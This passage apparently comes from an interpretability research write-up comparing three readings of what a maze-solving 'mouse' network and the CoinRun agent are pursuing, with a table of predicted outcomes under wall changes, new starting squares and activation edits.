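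He also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. No such change exists for a ball in a valley, because the shape of the ground determines where it ends up. In the 5×5 network, changing one activation out of 32,768 often redirects the mouse. This makes the mouse more like the robot than the ball, although the edit doesn't work for every destination.

### Which observations separate the readings

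All three readings are compatible with a policy reaching its usual destination from its usual start. Their predictions differ more when someone changes the level, the starting square or the network. The table compares these predictions for a mouse or runner that detects the change and can still navigate.

| Test | Single reward | Several goals | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end wall becomes permeable | The runner stays or returns if the reward is for being at the wall, and continues if it is for going right | The runner continues unless something beyond the wall activates another goal | The resting place may change, because the wall is part of the system |
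| A wall blocks the usual route and a longer one opens | The mouse takes the detour if the destination is still worth more than the alternative | The mouse may switch goals or stop, depending on what the detour takes it past | If the mouse still arrives, the target is robust to this change |
| The mouse starts elsewhere | One set of values fits the basin boundaries in every maze | The boundaries depend on which features are near the mouse | The new start shows how far a basin extends |
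| Someone edits an activation | A false cheese location changes the choice as real cheese there would | Removing one goal leaves the others active | A small edit may create a new target |

Only the permeable wall test has produced a fairly clear result. The CoinRun agent went through the wall, which is evidence against a reward for standing beside it. The agent could still be pursuing a single reward for going right, or it could simply have a habit of going right.

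The closest evidence on blocked routes comes from a maze edited by Mini and colleagues, in which a longer path to the cheese made the mouse much less likely to seek it. This is consistent with both the single-reward and several-goals readings, but the size of the effect is hard to explain if the mouse uses the training discount. At that discount, an extra 20 steps reduces the cheese's value by only about 2%, which should affect the mouse's choice only if the two destinations were almost equally attractive. However, the mouse could behave as though it discounted the future more steeply than its training did.

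Researchers could test the prediction about starting squares with vector fields for many mazes. A player that places fixed values on the cheese and the corner should switch between them at the same difference in path length in every maze. Suppose the path from the cheese to the corner in seed 59,195 is 40 steps long. The mouse leaves for the corner from three squares north of the cheese. If the boundary is about two squares from the cheese, the mouse prefers the corner unless the cheese is about 36 steps closer. A mouse with that preference would rarely choose the cheese, but the 5×5 mouse usually does. If the real path is close to 40 steps, one fixed pair of values is unlikely to fit, though a reward that values cheese less in some places than in others still could.

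The edits so far don't distinguish a single reward from several goals, because a mouse with one reward covering both the cheese and the corner would also go to the corner once the cheese signal was gone. Removing the attraction of the corner would be more informative. A mouse with a single reward should then go to the cheese from every square, while one with a separate cheese goal that becomes active mainly near cheese should still ignore distant cheese and wander or stop somewhere else. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, so this test still needs an edit that removes that attraction.
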